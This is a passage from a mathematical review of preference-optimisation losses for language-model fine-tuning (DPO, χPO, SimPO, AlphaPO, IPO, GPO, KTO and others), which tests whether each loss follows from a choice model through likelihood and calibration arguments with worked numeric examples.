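| KL | β log u | 0.069 | −0.139 | 0.208 |
| Yes/no log losses | β × change in log-odds | 0.070 | −0.140 | 0.210 |
| Squared distance | 2β(π − π_ref) | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Jensen–Shannon | β log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.029 | −0.092 | 0.120 |
| Forward KL | −β/u | 0.050 | −0.300 | 0.350 |
| χ² plus KL | β(u + log u) | 0.169 | −0.214 | 0.383 |

All six gaps can go into the same sigmoid, so each penalty gives a loss that follows from Bradley–Terry. But the losses change the policy in different ways. Under forward KL, for example, the chosen answer's reward can rise by at most β, and most of the gap comes from making the rejected answer less likely.

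Jiao and colleagues also prove that KL is the only Bregman divergence that is an f-divergence. Any other choice of f therefore takes f-DPO outside the class that Zhou and colleagues derive, as they acknowledge. This makes no difference within a single round of training, because for a fixed reference an f-divergence is a convex function of π, and the Bregman divergence it generates is the same f-divergence. But when the reference changes, so does the generating function. Suppose an answer's probability doubles in each of two rounds while a competing answer's stays the same. Under forward KL, each round implies a reward gain of 0.5β, or β in total. If the probability quadruples in one round, the gain is only 0.75β. Under KL, the gain is β log 4 either way.

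Wang and colleagues got more varied answers by replacing the KL regulariser. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and sampled 25 answers per prompt. With KL, accuracy was 67.19 per cent, and 15.1 per cent of the word pairs in the answers were distinct. With forward KL, accuracy fell to 54.30 per cent and distinct word pairs rose to 21.0 per cent. With Jensen–Shannon, accuracy was 66.80 per cent and distinct word pairs were 15.9 per cent. All the reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 examples. If so, KL beat Jensen–Shannon by a single example, and forward KL was within two standard errors of 50 per cent. KL's lead over forward KL is too large to be chance, so forward KL's extra variety came with a large loss of accuracy.

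### A stronger penalty for rare answers

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, changed the penalty for a different reason. Preference data contain few of the answers that the reference policy rarely gives, so the learned reward may be badly wrong about them. They argue that KL does too little to keep the policy away from such answers. The χ² divergence, which averages (u − 1)²/2 over the reference, grows much faster than KL when u is large. It also bounds how much the reward error can grow when answers come from the new policy instead of the reference.

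With χ² alone, the optimal ratio would be u = 1 + (r − λ)/β. An answer whose reward is more than β below λ would need a negative probability, so the optimal policy gives it zero probability and the formula for the implicit reward fails. Huang and colleagues add the KL divergence, whose slope goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the optimal u stays positive. Their method, χPO, replaces log u in DPO's loss with u + log u and limits the size of the reward gap.

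This changes how far the policy must move. If β is 0.1 and only the chosen answer's probability changes, DPO has to multiply that probability by 485 million to reach a reward gap of 2, while χPO has to multiply it by 18.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on coverage, the average of π/π_ref over answers drawn from π. A policy that always gives the same answer has coverage 2 if the reference assigns that answer probability 1/2, and coverage 1000 if the reference assigns it 1/1000. With suitable β, the number of records χPO needs to match a given policy grows in proportion to that policy's coverage. For DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The guarantee assumes that people choose according to Bradley–Terry, that the model can represent the optimal policy, and that the reward gaps are bounded.

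They then compared the methods on summarising Reddit posts, using a model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table gives average win rates over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
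| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, χPO and DPO perform too similarly to tell apart, but χPO tolerates a weak penalty or long training much better. Part of this advantage is expected, because the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO.

Huang and colleagues also describe a version that trains in rounds, for preferences that no reward function can represent. It keeps the original reference policy throughout and adds a second penalty on the distance from the previous round's policy. This second penalty is the Bregman divergence generated by the original penalty, so the generating function stays the same from round to round.

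### Correcting for length

DPO's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same change per token counts for more in a long answer. If every token becomes 1 per cent more likely, the log-probability of a 200-token answer rises by about 2.0 and that of a 50-token answer by about 0.5. SimPO (Meng and colleagues, 2024) averages over tokens instead. Its reward is β log π(y|x)/n, where n is the number of tokens, and its loss also includes a margin term. Park and colleagues (2024) keep the sum and add a term proportional to n.

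Zhou and colleagues derive both corrections by representing all the tokens in an answer with one probability, t. They choose t to have the smallest total Bregman divergence from the token probabilities p₁, …, p_n. The slope of φ at t must then equal the average of its slopes at those probabilities.

For KL, φ(p) = p log p, so log t is the average of the log p_k. This makes t the geometric mean of the p_k, and log t = log π(y|x)/n, as in SimPO.

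For the Itakura–Saito divergence, φ(p) = −log p, and 1/t is the average of the 1/p_k, so t is the harmonic mean of the p_k. Zhou and colleagues write log t = log π(y|x) + αn, which has the form of Park and colleagues' correction.

Take a three-token answer with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and a six-token answer in which the same probabilities occur twice.

| | Three tokens | Six tokens |
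|---|---|---|
| log π(y\|x) | −1.833 | −3.665 |
| Log of geometric mean | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| Log of harmonic mean | −0.651 | −0.651 |
| α, if the added term is αn | 0.394 | 0.502 |
| α, if the added term is α(n − 1) | 0.591 | 0.603 |

Both means treat the two answers alike, as a length correction should. But α is larger for the longer answer, so no single value of α is right for both. Zhou and colleagues note this bias in their appendix, trace it to a factor of (n − 1)/n in the bounds on α, and suggest multiplying α by n − 1 instead of n. In the example, this almost removes the difference.

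The derivation supports the additive term less strongly than the division. The derived α depends on the token probabilities, so it varies between answers and changes during training, whereas a designer who adds αn normally fixes α in advance. The formula also fits the geometric mean of the short answer, with α = 0.407, so it is not specific to the harmonic mean. A fixed α has a simpler interpretation, because it gives the same loss as DPO with a reference policy that makes each answer less likely by a factor of e^(−αn/β) and so favours short answers.

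Another problem with both corrections is that the optimality conditions apply to a probability distribution over answers, but the geometric means of the token probabilities do not add up to one across all possible answers. For example, if four two-token answers each have probability 1/4, with every token at 1/2, their geometric means add up to 2.

One way around this for SimPO is to define φ as the sum over answers of (π log π − π)/n, where n is each answer's length. This function is convex, and its Bregman divergence gives the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref)/n while π remains a true distribution. If the reference policy picks every token uniformly at random, (log π_ref)/n is the same for all answers and cancels, which leaves SimPO's reward, so in this sense SimPO does have a reference policy.

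### AlphaPO

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, combined length normalisation with one of the f-DPO rewards. They took the formula (1 − u^(−α))/α, which comes from a family called α-divergences, and replaced the ratio u with the geometric mean m of the answer's token probabilities:

r(x, y) = β (1 − m^(−α))/α.

This α is a shape parameter, unrelated to the length term above. As α approaches zero, the reward approaches SimPO's β log m. At α = 1, the reward is β(1 − 1/m), which changes more steeply than β log m when m is small.

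Zhou and colleagues warn that this reward can break properness. Ignoring length, suppose three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a forecaster's loss is 1/q − 1, where q is the probability stated for the answer that occurs. This is the loss for α = 1. The forecaster minimises expected loss by stating about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 instead of the true probabilities. But AlphaPO uses only differences between rewards, and adding a suitable term shared by all answers makes the loss proper without changing those differences. Since the reward rises with the answer's probability, there is a convex penalty with that slope, so AlphaPO's reward gap belongs to the Bregman class.

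AlphaPO's gains are moderate. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with each method and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares answers. AlphaPO reached 45.37 per cent, SimPO 42.05 and DPO 39.18. On Gemma-2-9B, AlphaPO also had the best length-corrected win rate, but SimPO and DPO did slightly better on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. AlphaPO has one more adjustable setting than SimPO, α, which Gupta and colleagues tuned separately for each model. They found that values slightly above zero worked best. SimPO's training often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected answers, and they attribute AlphaPO's improvement to a smaller fall for the chosen ones.

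## Two tests of whether a loss follows from a choice model

A loss curve g(z) can be "derived from a choice model" in two senses, whichever regulariser defines the reward gap z. In the first, g(z) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, as in DPO. In the second, minimising g over many records leads to the gap at which the model's choice probability equals the true one. Each sense can be tested with a few lines of calculus, and the exponential loss passes one test but fails the other.

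### The likelihood test

If g is a negative log-likelihood, the probability of choosing an answer whose reward is higher by z is F(z) = e^(−g(z)). When everyone has to choose, the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to one:

e^(−g(z)) + e^(−g(−z)) = 1 for every z.

Any decreasing curve that satisfies this equation is the negative log-likelihood of a choice model without abstention. DPO's logistic curve satisfies it because e^(−g(z)) is σ(z), and σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1.

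The exponential loss, e^(−z), comes from the classification algorithm AdaBoost. It is larger than the logistic loss at every gap, so both of its probabilities are smaller than Bradley–Terry's and their sum is always less than one. For two equally good answers, the sum is 2e^(−1) = 0.736, so 26 per cent of people would have to abstain. The sum approaches one as the gap grows, so people would abstain mainly when the answers are about equally good, which is plausible.

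But preference records usually leave out the people who abstained, which invalidates this interpretation. Suppose people choose with probability F(z) = e^(−e^(−z)), and the true gap is 2. Then 87.3 per cent choose the better answer, 0.06 per cent choose the worse one, and the rest leave no record. On the remaining records, the average exponential loss is lowest at a gap of 3.63 instead of 2. The correct likelihood for such records is F(z)/(F(z) + F(−z)), the probability of the choice given that the person made one. The likelihoods of the two possible choices always add up to one.

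The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), has the opposite problem. The sum exceeds one whenever the gap is larger than about 0.82 in either direction, but the probabilities of the two choices cannot add up to more than one. At z = 1, for example, the sum is 1 + e^(−2) ≈ 1.135.

Adding a constant c to a loss does not affect training, but it multiplies both probabilities by e^(−c). With c = 0.127, the hinge loss's two probabilities never sum to more than one, so the loss passes the test if people may abstain. The same method works for any decreasing loss bounded below by some m, because adding log 2 − m keeps both probabilities at or below one half. The test therefore excludes very little once abstention and added constants are both allowed.

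The resulting models can be absurd. The hinge loss, for example, implies that 35 per cent of people abstain when two answers are equally good, nobody abstains when the gap between them is 1, and 12 per cent abstain when one is vastly better.

Without abstention, the likelihood test is strict, but its result depends on the scale of the loss. Halving DPO's loss has the same effect on plain gradient descent as halving the learning rate, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. But it raises the sum at z = 0 from 1 to 1.414, so the halved loss fails the test. A fair test therefore has to allow rescaling the loss as well as adding a constant. The exponential and hinge losses still fail, because no scale and constant make their sums equal to one at every gap.

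### The calibration test

Now suppose that a share p of people choose answer A over answer B, and let z be A's reward minus B's. Each record in which A wins adds g(z) to the loss, and each record in which B wins adds g(−z). The expected loss is

p g(z) + (1 − p) g(−z).

At its lowest point the slope is zero, so p g′(z) = (1 − p) g′(−z). Solving for p gives the only choice function to which g can be calibrated:

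F(z) = g′(−z) / [g′(z) + g′(−z)].

For a decreasing curve, this means the odds p/(1 − p) equal the gradient weight at −z divided by the gradient weight at z. If three people in four choose A, there are three times as many records in A's favour as in B's, so the gap stops moving when each record in B's favour has three times the weight of each record in A's.

The formula finds a point where the slope is zero, which need not be a minimum. But if w(z) is the gradient weight, the slope of the expected loss is

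[w(z) + w(−z)] × [F(z) − p].

When F is increasing, the expected loss falls until F(z) reaches p and then rises. This argument does not require g to be convex.

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, prove the same formula for classification in general. They call a curve of the form ℓ₁(F(z)) a composite loss and the inverse of F its link. They conclude that, unless a loss curve has flat stretches, only one link makes it proper, so using any other link to convert its scores to probabilities gives inconsistent estimates.

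A curve that passes the likelihood test without abstention also passes the calibration test, with the same F. The reverse is not true, so calibration is the weaker condition. Calibration does not allow abstention, though, because its formula makes F(z) and F(−z) sum to one. Zhou and colleagues prove that any monotone loss fits any choice model. Their theorem avoids this restriction by letting the loss for the opposite outcome differ from g(−z).

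### Results for seven loss curves

For the logistic loss, the gradient weight is σ(−z), so F(z) = σ(z)/(σ(−z) + σ(z)) = σ(z). For the exponential loss, it is e^(−z), and

F(z) = e^z / (e^(−z) + e^z) = σ(2z).

This is Bradley–Terry with rescaled gaps, and halving β cancels the factor of 2. The exponential loss is therefore calibrated to Bradley–Terry, although it is not the negative log-likelihood of any choice model without abstention.

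The parabola (z − 1)² has slope 2(z − 1), which gives F(z) = (1 + z)/2. This line rises from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1. For gaps outside that range, F(z) is below 0 or above 1, so it can't be a probability.

For the hinge, the expected loss between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2p − 1)z. It falls in a straight line if p is above one half, and beyond z = 1 it rises unless p is exactly 1. The best gap is thus 1 whether 51 or 99 per cent of people prefer the answer. Reid and Williamson explain this failure by replacing the hinge's corner with a smooth bend whose sharpness is α. With α = 10, a gap of 0.5 stands for a probability of 0.502 and a gap of 1.5 for 0.993. As the bend sharpens, every gap between −1 and 1 comes to stand for one half. (They print the limit as α → 0, but the curve approaches the hinge as α grows.)

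For a symmetric loss, g(z) + g(−z) is constant, so the gradient weights at z and −z are equal. F is then one half everywhere, so no choice model fits. If p is even slightly above one half, the expected loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still recommends such losses for mislabelled data, because it requires only that the rewards rank the answers correctly.

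The table applies both tests to seven curves. The "sum" columns give e^(−g(z)) + e^(−g(−z)). The last two columns give the gap that minimises expected loss when 75 or 99 per cent of people prefer one answer.

| Loss curve | Sum at z = 0 | Sum at z = 1 | Sum at very large z | Calibrated choice function | Best gap, 75% | Best gap, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1 | 1 | 1 | σ(z) | 1.10 | 4.60 |
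| Exponential, e^(−z) | 0.736 | 0.758 | 1 | σ(2z) | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| Savage, σ(−z)² | 1.558 | 1.516 | 1.368 | σ(z) | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| Parabola (IPO), (z − 1)² | 0.736 | 1.018 | 0 | (1 + z)/2 from −1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Truncated parabola, max(0, 1 − z)² | 0.736 | 1.018 | 1 | The same line, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Hinge (SLiC-HF), max(0, 1 − z) | 0.736 | 1.135 | 1 | None: 1/2 between −1 and 1, then a jump | 1 | 1 |
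| Sigmoid (symmetric), σ(−z) | 1.213 | 1.246 | 1.368 | None: 1/2 everywhere | Infinite | Infinite |

The non-convex Savage loss is calibrated to the same choice function as DPO's loss, so by the standard of calibration it follows from Bradley–Terry just as well. Every smooth, decreasing, strictly convex loss is also calibrated to some choice function, because its gradient weight w(z) falls as z increases, so the ratio w(−z)/w(z) must rise.

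Once F is known, the formula g(z) = ℓ₁(F(z)) also gives the proper loss behind each curve. The exponential loss comes from ℓ₁(q) = √((1 − q)/q), and IPO's parabola comes from ℓ₁(q) = 4(1 − q)². The parabola and the Savage loss therefore use the same square loss on probabilities, up to scale, but F is a straight line for the parabola and the sigmoid for the Savage loss.

Zhou and colleagues also match the square loss to a straight-line choice function, but the loss they list is wrong. With their scale parameter set to 1, it is (z − 1/2)² for gaps z between 0 and 1/2 and linear for negative gaps. Its calibrated choice function between 0 and 1/2 is 1/(2 − 2z), which gives 0.667 at z = 0.25, whereas their straight line gives 0.625. The loss that matches their choice function is (1 − z)²/4 for gaps between −1 and 1.

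### What calibration leaves open

A choice function F fixes only the ratio between the gradient weights at −z and z. A designer can freely choose the weights for correctly ranked pairs, and F then determines the weights for misranked ones. Under the sigmoid, a pair with a gap of −2 must have e² ≈ 7.39 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 2. These weights are 0.881 and 0.119 for DPO, and 0.185 and 0.025 for the Savage loss.

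This freedom makes no difference to the optimum if one set of rewards can reproduce every choice probability, because each comparison then reaches its own minimum. If no set of rewards can, the losses settle on different compromises. Suppose the better answer wins 75 per cent of the time in all three comparisons among a, b and c. Bradley–Terry cannot fit this, because two steps of 75 per cent imply 90 per cent for the outer pair. The best fits are:

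| Loss curve | Neighbouring answers | Outer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.681 | 0.819 |
| Exponential | 0.675 | 0.812 |
| Savage | 0.694 | 0.837 |

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the compromise reached by training with the logistic loss is the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest KL divergence from the true choice probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data.

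They also show that data can follow Bradley–Terry without any human choosing that way. This happens when one source writes the chosen answers and another independently writes the rejected ones. Suppose a strong model gives answers A and B probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, and a weak model gives them 0.01 and 0.03. A pair with A chosen and B rejected has probability 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, and the reverse has 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Among records that compare the two, A is the chosen answer six times in seven. Bradley–Terry reproduces this with a reward equal to the logarithm of the strong model's probability divided by the weak model's. For such data, a loss calibrated to the sigmoid recovers the right probabilities, but they reflect how likely each model is to write each answer, not anyone's preferences.

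### Generalised Preference Optimisation

Tang and colleagues define a family of losses, Generalised Preference Optimisation (GPO), without starting from a choice model. They allow any convex curve that slopes downwards at z = 0. They attribute the use of reward differences to the RLHF objective, which assumes that each answer has a single score. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF also holds for any such curve if the reward model uses the same curve.

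Tang and colleagues' condition guarantees less than calibration does. If more than half of people prefer an answer, the gap with the lowest expected loss is positive, but the size of the majority cannot always be inferred from the size of the gap. The hinge loss is one case where it cannot. The proof also assumes that a model can score every pair separately. They conjecture that some of this also holds for models that give each answer one reward.

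GPO therefore contains many choice models, one for each curve that passes the calibration test. This helps explain GPO's finding about regularisation that, near z = 0, every smooth curve in the family behaves like IPO's parabola with β multiplied by g″(0)/|g′(0)|. That ratio is twice the slope of the calibrated choice function at zero. The ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for both the exponential loss and the parabola. When the choice function is steeper, a smaller gap corresponds to the same majority, so the policy stays closer to the reference.

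The choice function also determines how large the gap must be when a preference is certain. The sigmoid reaches 1 only at an infinite gap, while IPO's line reaches it at a gap of 1. In a toy problem with three answers and one record for each pair, Tang and colleagues found that the logistic, exponential and Savage losses drove the policy towards always giving the top answer, while the hinge and the two parabolas did not.

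On summarisation, with an 11-billion-parameter model as the judge, all the losses reached similar peak win rates at a similar KL divergence from the starting policy. The best β was about 1 for the two parabolas and about 10 for most of the others. Based on the slopes at zero, the best β should differ by only a factor of 2 between the logistic loss and the parabola, and not at all between the exponential loss and the parabola, so behaviour at large gaps must also matter. In a further comparison judged by the language model PaLM 2, the choice of β mattered more than the choice of curve.

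### IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) has a derivation of its own. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, begin with the objective

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the policy writes y, a fixed source μ writes y′, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The function Ψ determines how much a given chance of winning is worth. If Ψ is the log-odds and people choose according to Bradley–Terry, the average is the reward of y minus a constant, and the optimum is the same as in RLHF and DPO.

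Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that the log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41, but raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.31. A certain win has infinite log-odds, so the best policy never gives the losing answer, however large τ is. This problem is common in real data sets, because when two answers are compared only once, the winner looks certain to win. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected than DPO because developers regularise its separate reward model, which keeps the rewards finite.

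IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so an answer's reward is its average chance of beating an answer from μ. Write h for the log-ratio gap without β, so that z = βh. At the optimum, h equals the difference between the two answers' average win probabilities, divided by τ. Nobody knows those averages, but one recorded choice can stand in for them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use each record in both orders, with a target of 1/τ when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. Up to a constant, the two squared errors average to

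[h − 1/(2τ)]².

This substitution works because h is a term for one answer minus a term for the other, and the two answers are drawn independently from μ. Setting β = 2τ turns the loss into the parabola (z − 1)², up to scale. For a single record with β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of chosen to rejected probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, whereas DPO has no finite optimum.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls IPO "preference model free", but the calibration test gives it a choice function, the straight line. An example shows that both descriptions are correct. Suppose answers a, b and c follow Bradley–Terry, so that b beats a and c beats b 75 per cent of the time, and c beats a 90 per cent of the time. If μ gives each answer equally often, their average win probabilities against answers drawn from μ are 0.283,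 0.500 and 0.717. IPO recovers the differences between these averages exactly. However, the straight line converts those differences into choice probabilities of 0.717 for neighbouring answers and 0.933 for the outer pair, when the true values are 0.75 and 0.90. IPO therefore needs a choice model to recover the probability for each pair, but not to recover average win rates.

The win-rate interpretation requires both answers to come independently from the same source. A data set does not meet this condition if a large model writes every chosen answer and a small model writes every rejected one.

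Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. In one of them, four answers have partly cyclic preferences, and at τ = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth answer, which beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time. They report that DPO favours the first answer, and attribute this to its 99 per cent win rate against the second. But favouring the first answer can't be DPO's optimum if the data compare all pairs equally often. At the optimum, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and the fourth answer averages 2.25 wins over one comparison with each rival, while the first averages 1.49. Because the reference policy is uniform, DPO must then also rank the fourth answer highest. The reported difference must come from uneven sampling or incomplete training.

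Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO and IPO separately on language models and found that DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, even though IPO assumes less about preferences. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises the further objection that IPO limits the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each one drifts from the reference. If both answers become a thousand times less likely, the ratio is unchanged. The objection applies equally to every other loss that depends only on z.

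Later work replaced IPO's fixed source μ with the current policy. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that minimising the IPO loss on fresh answers from this policy amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. At such an equilibrium, no other policy can do better against the current one. This goal still makes sense when preferences are cyclic.

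### SLiC-HF and KTO

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, 2023) combines a hinge loss with a supervised fine-tuning term. Despite the method's name, the hinge is not calibrated to a choice function. Its justification comes from support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest margin. The loss reaches zero at an adjustable threshold, which is the best reward gap for any majority short of unanimity. Neither test applies to the supervised term, because it does not depend on a reward gap.

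Kahneman–Tversky optimisation is further removed from pairwise choice. *KTO* (2024) draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each record contains one answer, labelled good or bad, so there is no reward gap between two answers and no probability of choosing one over the other.

Reid and Williamson's more general formula, which allows a separate loss curve for each outcome, can still test whether such a loss recovers the share of people who call an answer good. KTO values an answer by a sigmoid of v, its implicit reward minus the reference point. With equal weights for the two labels, the loss is 1 − σ(v) on a good answer and σ(v) on a bad one. If a share p of people call the answer good, the expected loss is

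p − (2p − 1) σ(v).

For a fixed reference point, this loss keeps falling as v grows whenever p is above one half. KTO therefore pushes v up without limit whether 51 or 99 per cent of people like the answer, just as a symmetric loss pushes up the reward gap. Unequal weights move the cut-off away from one half but do not make the best v depend on the size of the majority. Prospect theory explains the shape of KTO's loss, but minimising that loss cannot recover the share of people who approve of an answer.

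## The theorem that any monotone loss fits any choice model

The calibration test matches a loss curve to at most one choice function, whereas Zhou and colleagues prove that any strictly decreasing loss curve can go with any strictly increasing choice function. Both results are correct and do not conflict, because they concern different training objectives. The theorem describes a proper loss, which has two partial losses, while DPO-style training uses only one of them.

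### The statement and its proof

Let g be a strictly decreasing loss curve and F a strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1. Then there is a strictly proper loss, with partial losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, such that

g(z) = ℓ₁(F(z)) for every gap z.

The curve need not be convex, and F need not have any connection with g. (Zhou and colleagues write the theorem for the mirror image ψ(z) = g(−z), which increases, and therefore pair it with ℓ₀. Swapping the names of the two outcomes turns one version into the other.)

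The proof constructs the loss. It begins by converting g into a function of a stated probability q:

ℓ₁(q) = g(F⁻¹(q)).

As q rises, the corresponding gap rises and g falls, so ℓ₁ decreases. It remains to find a partner ℓ₀ that makes honesty optimal. The slope of the expected loss, p ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p) ℓ₀(q), has to be zero at q = p for every true probability p, which requires

ℓ₀′(q) = −[q/(1 − q)] ℓ₁′(q).

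With this partner, the slope of the expected loss is −ℓ₁′(q)(q − p)/(1 − q). Since ℓ₁ decreases, the expected loss falls until q reaches p and then rises, so the loss is strictly proper.

Zhou and colleagues also cover curves without a derivative. They work with L(q), the expected loss of an honest forecaster. For a fixed forecast q, the expected loss is a straight line in the true probability, and for a proper loss this line touches L at q. At a true probability of 1 its height is ℓ₁(q), so ℓ₁(q) = L(q) + (1 − q) L′(q). Solving this equation for L and following the same line to a true probability of 0 gives the partner:

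ℓ₀(q) = K + ∫ ℓ₁(t)/(1 − t)² dt − [q/(1 − q)] ℓ₁(q).

The integral runs from any fixed starting point up to q, and K is an arbitrary constant.

Much of this predates DPO. Reid and Williamson noted that once a designer has chosen F and one partial loss, properness determines the other partial loss. Zhou and colleagues drop the assumption that the losses are differentiable and apply the result to preference optimisation.

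The symmetric sigmoid loss, g(z) = σ(−z), shows how much the theorem allows. It failed the calibration test completely, yet the theorem pairs it with the Bradley–Terry model. With F the sigmoid, ℓ₁(q) = 1 − q, which is also half of the absolute loss. The formula replaces that loss's other half, ℓ₀(q) = q, with

ℓ₀(q) = −q − log(1 − q).

When the true probability is 0.7, the honest forecast now has an expected loss of 0.361, compared with 0.491 for a forecast of 0.9. Under the absolute loss, the forecaster had a lower expected loss by exaggerating.

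### When the loss determines the choice function

DPO is a special case in which one proper loss determines both g and F. Zhou and colleagues call the connection between a loss and a choice function canonical if F is the inverse of ℓ₀(q) − ℓ₁(q). They call it composite in the general case, where F can be any increasing function.

The canonical case is special because its loss can be written as a convex conjugate. Let φ(q) = −L(q), which is convex. Its convex conjugate, φ*(z), is the largest value of qz − φ(q) over all q. Zhou and colleagues prove that φ*(z) = ℓ₀(F(z)) in a canonical connection. If the loss is also class-symmetric, meaning ℓ₀(q) = ℓ₁(1 − q), then the loss curve is g(z) = φ*(−z).

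The slope of a conjugate at z is the q that attains the maximum, which here is F(z). The gradient weight of g at z is therefore F(−z), the model's probability for the choice that was not made. In DPO, this weight is σ(−z). Since F(−z) falls as the gap grows, every canonical loss curve is convex, as Reid and Williamson also show. Non-convex curves require a composite connection. The Savage loss, for example, combines the square loss with the sigmoid instead of the square loss's canonical choice function, which is a straight line.

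The duality also shows that designers who want a particular choice model without abstention can use the loss curve whose gradient weight is F(−z). The weights at −z and z then have the ratio F(z)/F(−z), as the calibration test requires. For the probit model, the gradient weight is the cumulative normal distribution at −z.

DPO's connection is canonical, and its log loss is class-symmetric. DPO also uses the log loss to generate the KL regulariser. Zhou and colleagues define a wider family, Proper-Proper Preference Optimization (PPPO), which keeps the canonical connection but allows a different proper loss to generate the regulariser. They place five methods in or near this family. The table sets the square loss's scale parameter to 1 and corrects the formula for its curve.

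| Method | Loss behind the regulariser | Loss behind the choice function | Choice function F(z) | Canonical loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log | Log | σ(z) | log(1 + e^(−z)) |
| ORPO | Yes/no log losses | Log | σ(z) | log(1 + e^(−z)) |
| AlphaPO | A power of the probability | Log | σ(z) | log(1 + e^(−z)) |
| IPO | Log | Square | (1 + z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | (1 − z)²/4 for gaps from −1 to 1 |
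| RRHF | Log | Matushita | ½[1 + z/√(z² + μ²)] | [√(z² + μ²) − z]/2 |

RRHF, a 2023 method for learning from ranked answers, fits only as a limiting case. The Matushita loss has ℓ₁(q) = (μ/2)√((1 − q)/q), where μ is a positive number. (Zhou and colleagues omit the factor of 1/2, which makes this formula inconsistent with their other two.) Its choice function approaches certainty slowly as the gap between two answers grows. With μ = 1, people choose an answer that is worse by 10 about once in 400 comparisons, compared with once in 22,000 under Bradley–Terry.

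As μ shrinks to zero, the curve becomes RRHF's ranking loss, max(0, −z), and the choice function becomes a step, so that people always choose the better answer. But a step function cannot describe people who disagree. If 80 per cent prefer one answer, the expected ranking loss is 0.2z for positive z and −0.8z for negative z. It is lowest at z = 0, where the two answers tie, and the same is true for any majority short of unanimity. RRHF's loss is also flat for positive z, so the theorem does not cover it.

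### The case for forgetting the choice model

Zhou and colleagues observe that most successors to DPO still rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which they describe as a straitjacket. With their theorem, they write, a designer "can completely forget the human choice part" and choose only a proper loss, which turns the policy into a reward gap, and a monotone curve, which turns the gap into a loss. For any choice model that satisfies their axioms, some proper loss links it to that curve. They add that this could reduce the bias from building an algorithm around one choice model.

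They exclude loss curves that turn back up, such as IPO's parabola. The reason is visible in the construction. If F is the sigmoid, the parabola gives

ℓ₁(q) = [log(q/(1 − q)) − 1]²,

which rises once q exceeds 0.731. A forecaster would pay more for having given a higher probability to what happened, and no choice of ℓ₀ can make such a loss proper. With a straight-line choice function, the rise begins only where the probability reaches 1, which is why the parabola can pass the calibration test for gaps between −1 and 1.

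Zhou and colleagues consider the exclusion unsurprising, since non-monotone losses have long been known to cause problems in supervised learning. But the upturn in IPO's loss is there to keep the gap finite when a choice looks certain.

### What training on winners recovers

A proper loss recovers the true probability only if it scores the forecast with ℓ₁ for one outcome and ℓ₀ for the other. Zhou and colleagues describe preference learning as a problem with two outcomes, but their objective is the average over records of g(z) = ℓ₁(F(z)), where z is the winner's reward minus the loser's, and it omits ℓ₀. They do not calculate which probabilities this objective recovers, but an example is easy to work out.

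Take the exponential loss, g(z) = e^(−z), and the sigmoid choice function. A stated probability q corresponds to the gap log(q/(1 − q)), so

ℓ₁(q) = (1 − q)/q.

Its slope is −1/q². The partner's slope is therefore 1/[q(1 − q)], and

ℓ₀(q) = log(q/(1 − q)).

(In the mirrored notation of Zhou and colleagues, with p = 1 − q, the two functions are p/(1 − p) and −log(p/(1 − p)).) Suppose that 80 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. The expected value of the proper loss is

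0.8 (1 − q)/q + 0.2 log(q/(1 − q)).

This is 0.477 at q = 0.8 and 0.539 at q = 2/3, and its minimum is at 0.8, as the theorem requires.

Now train on the records instead. If z is A's reward minus B's, the average loss is

0.8 e^(−z) + 0.2 e^z.

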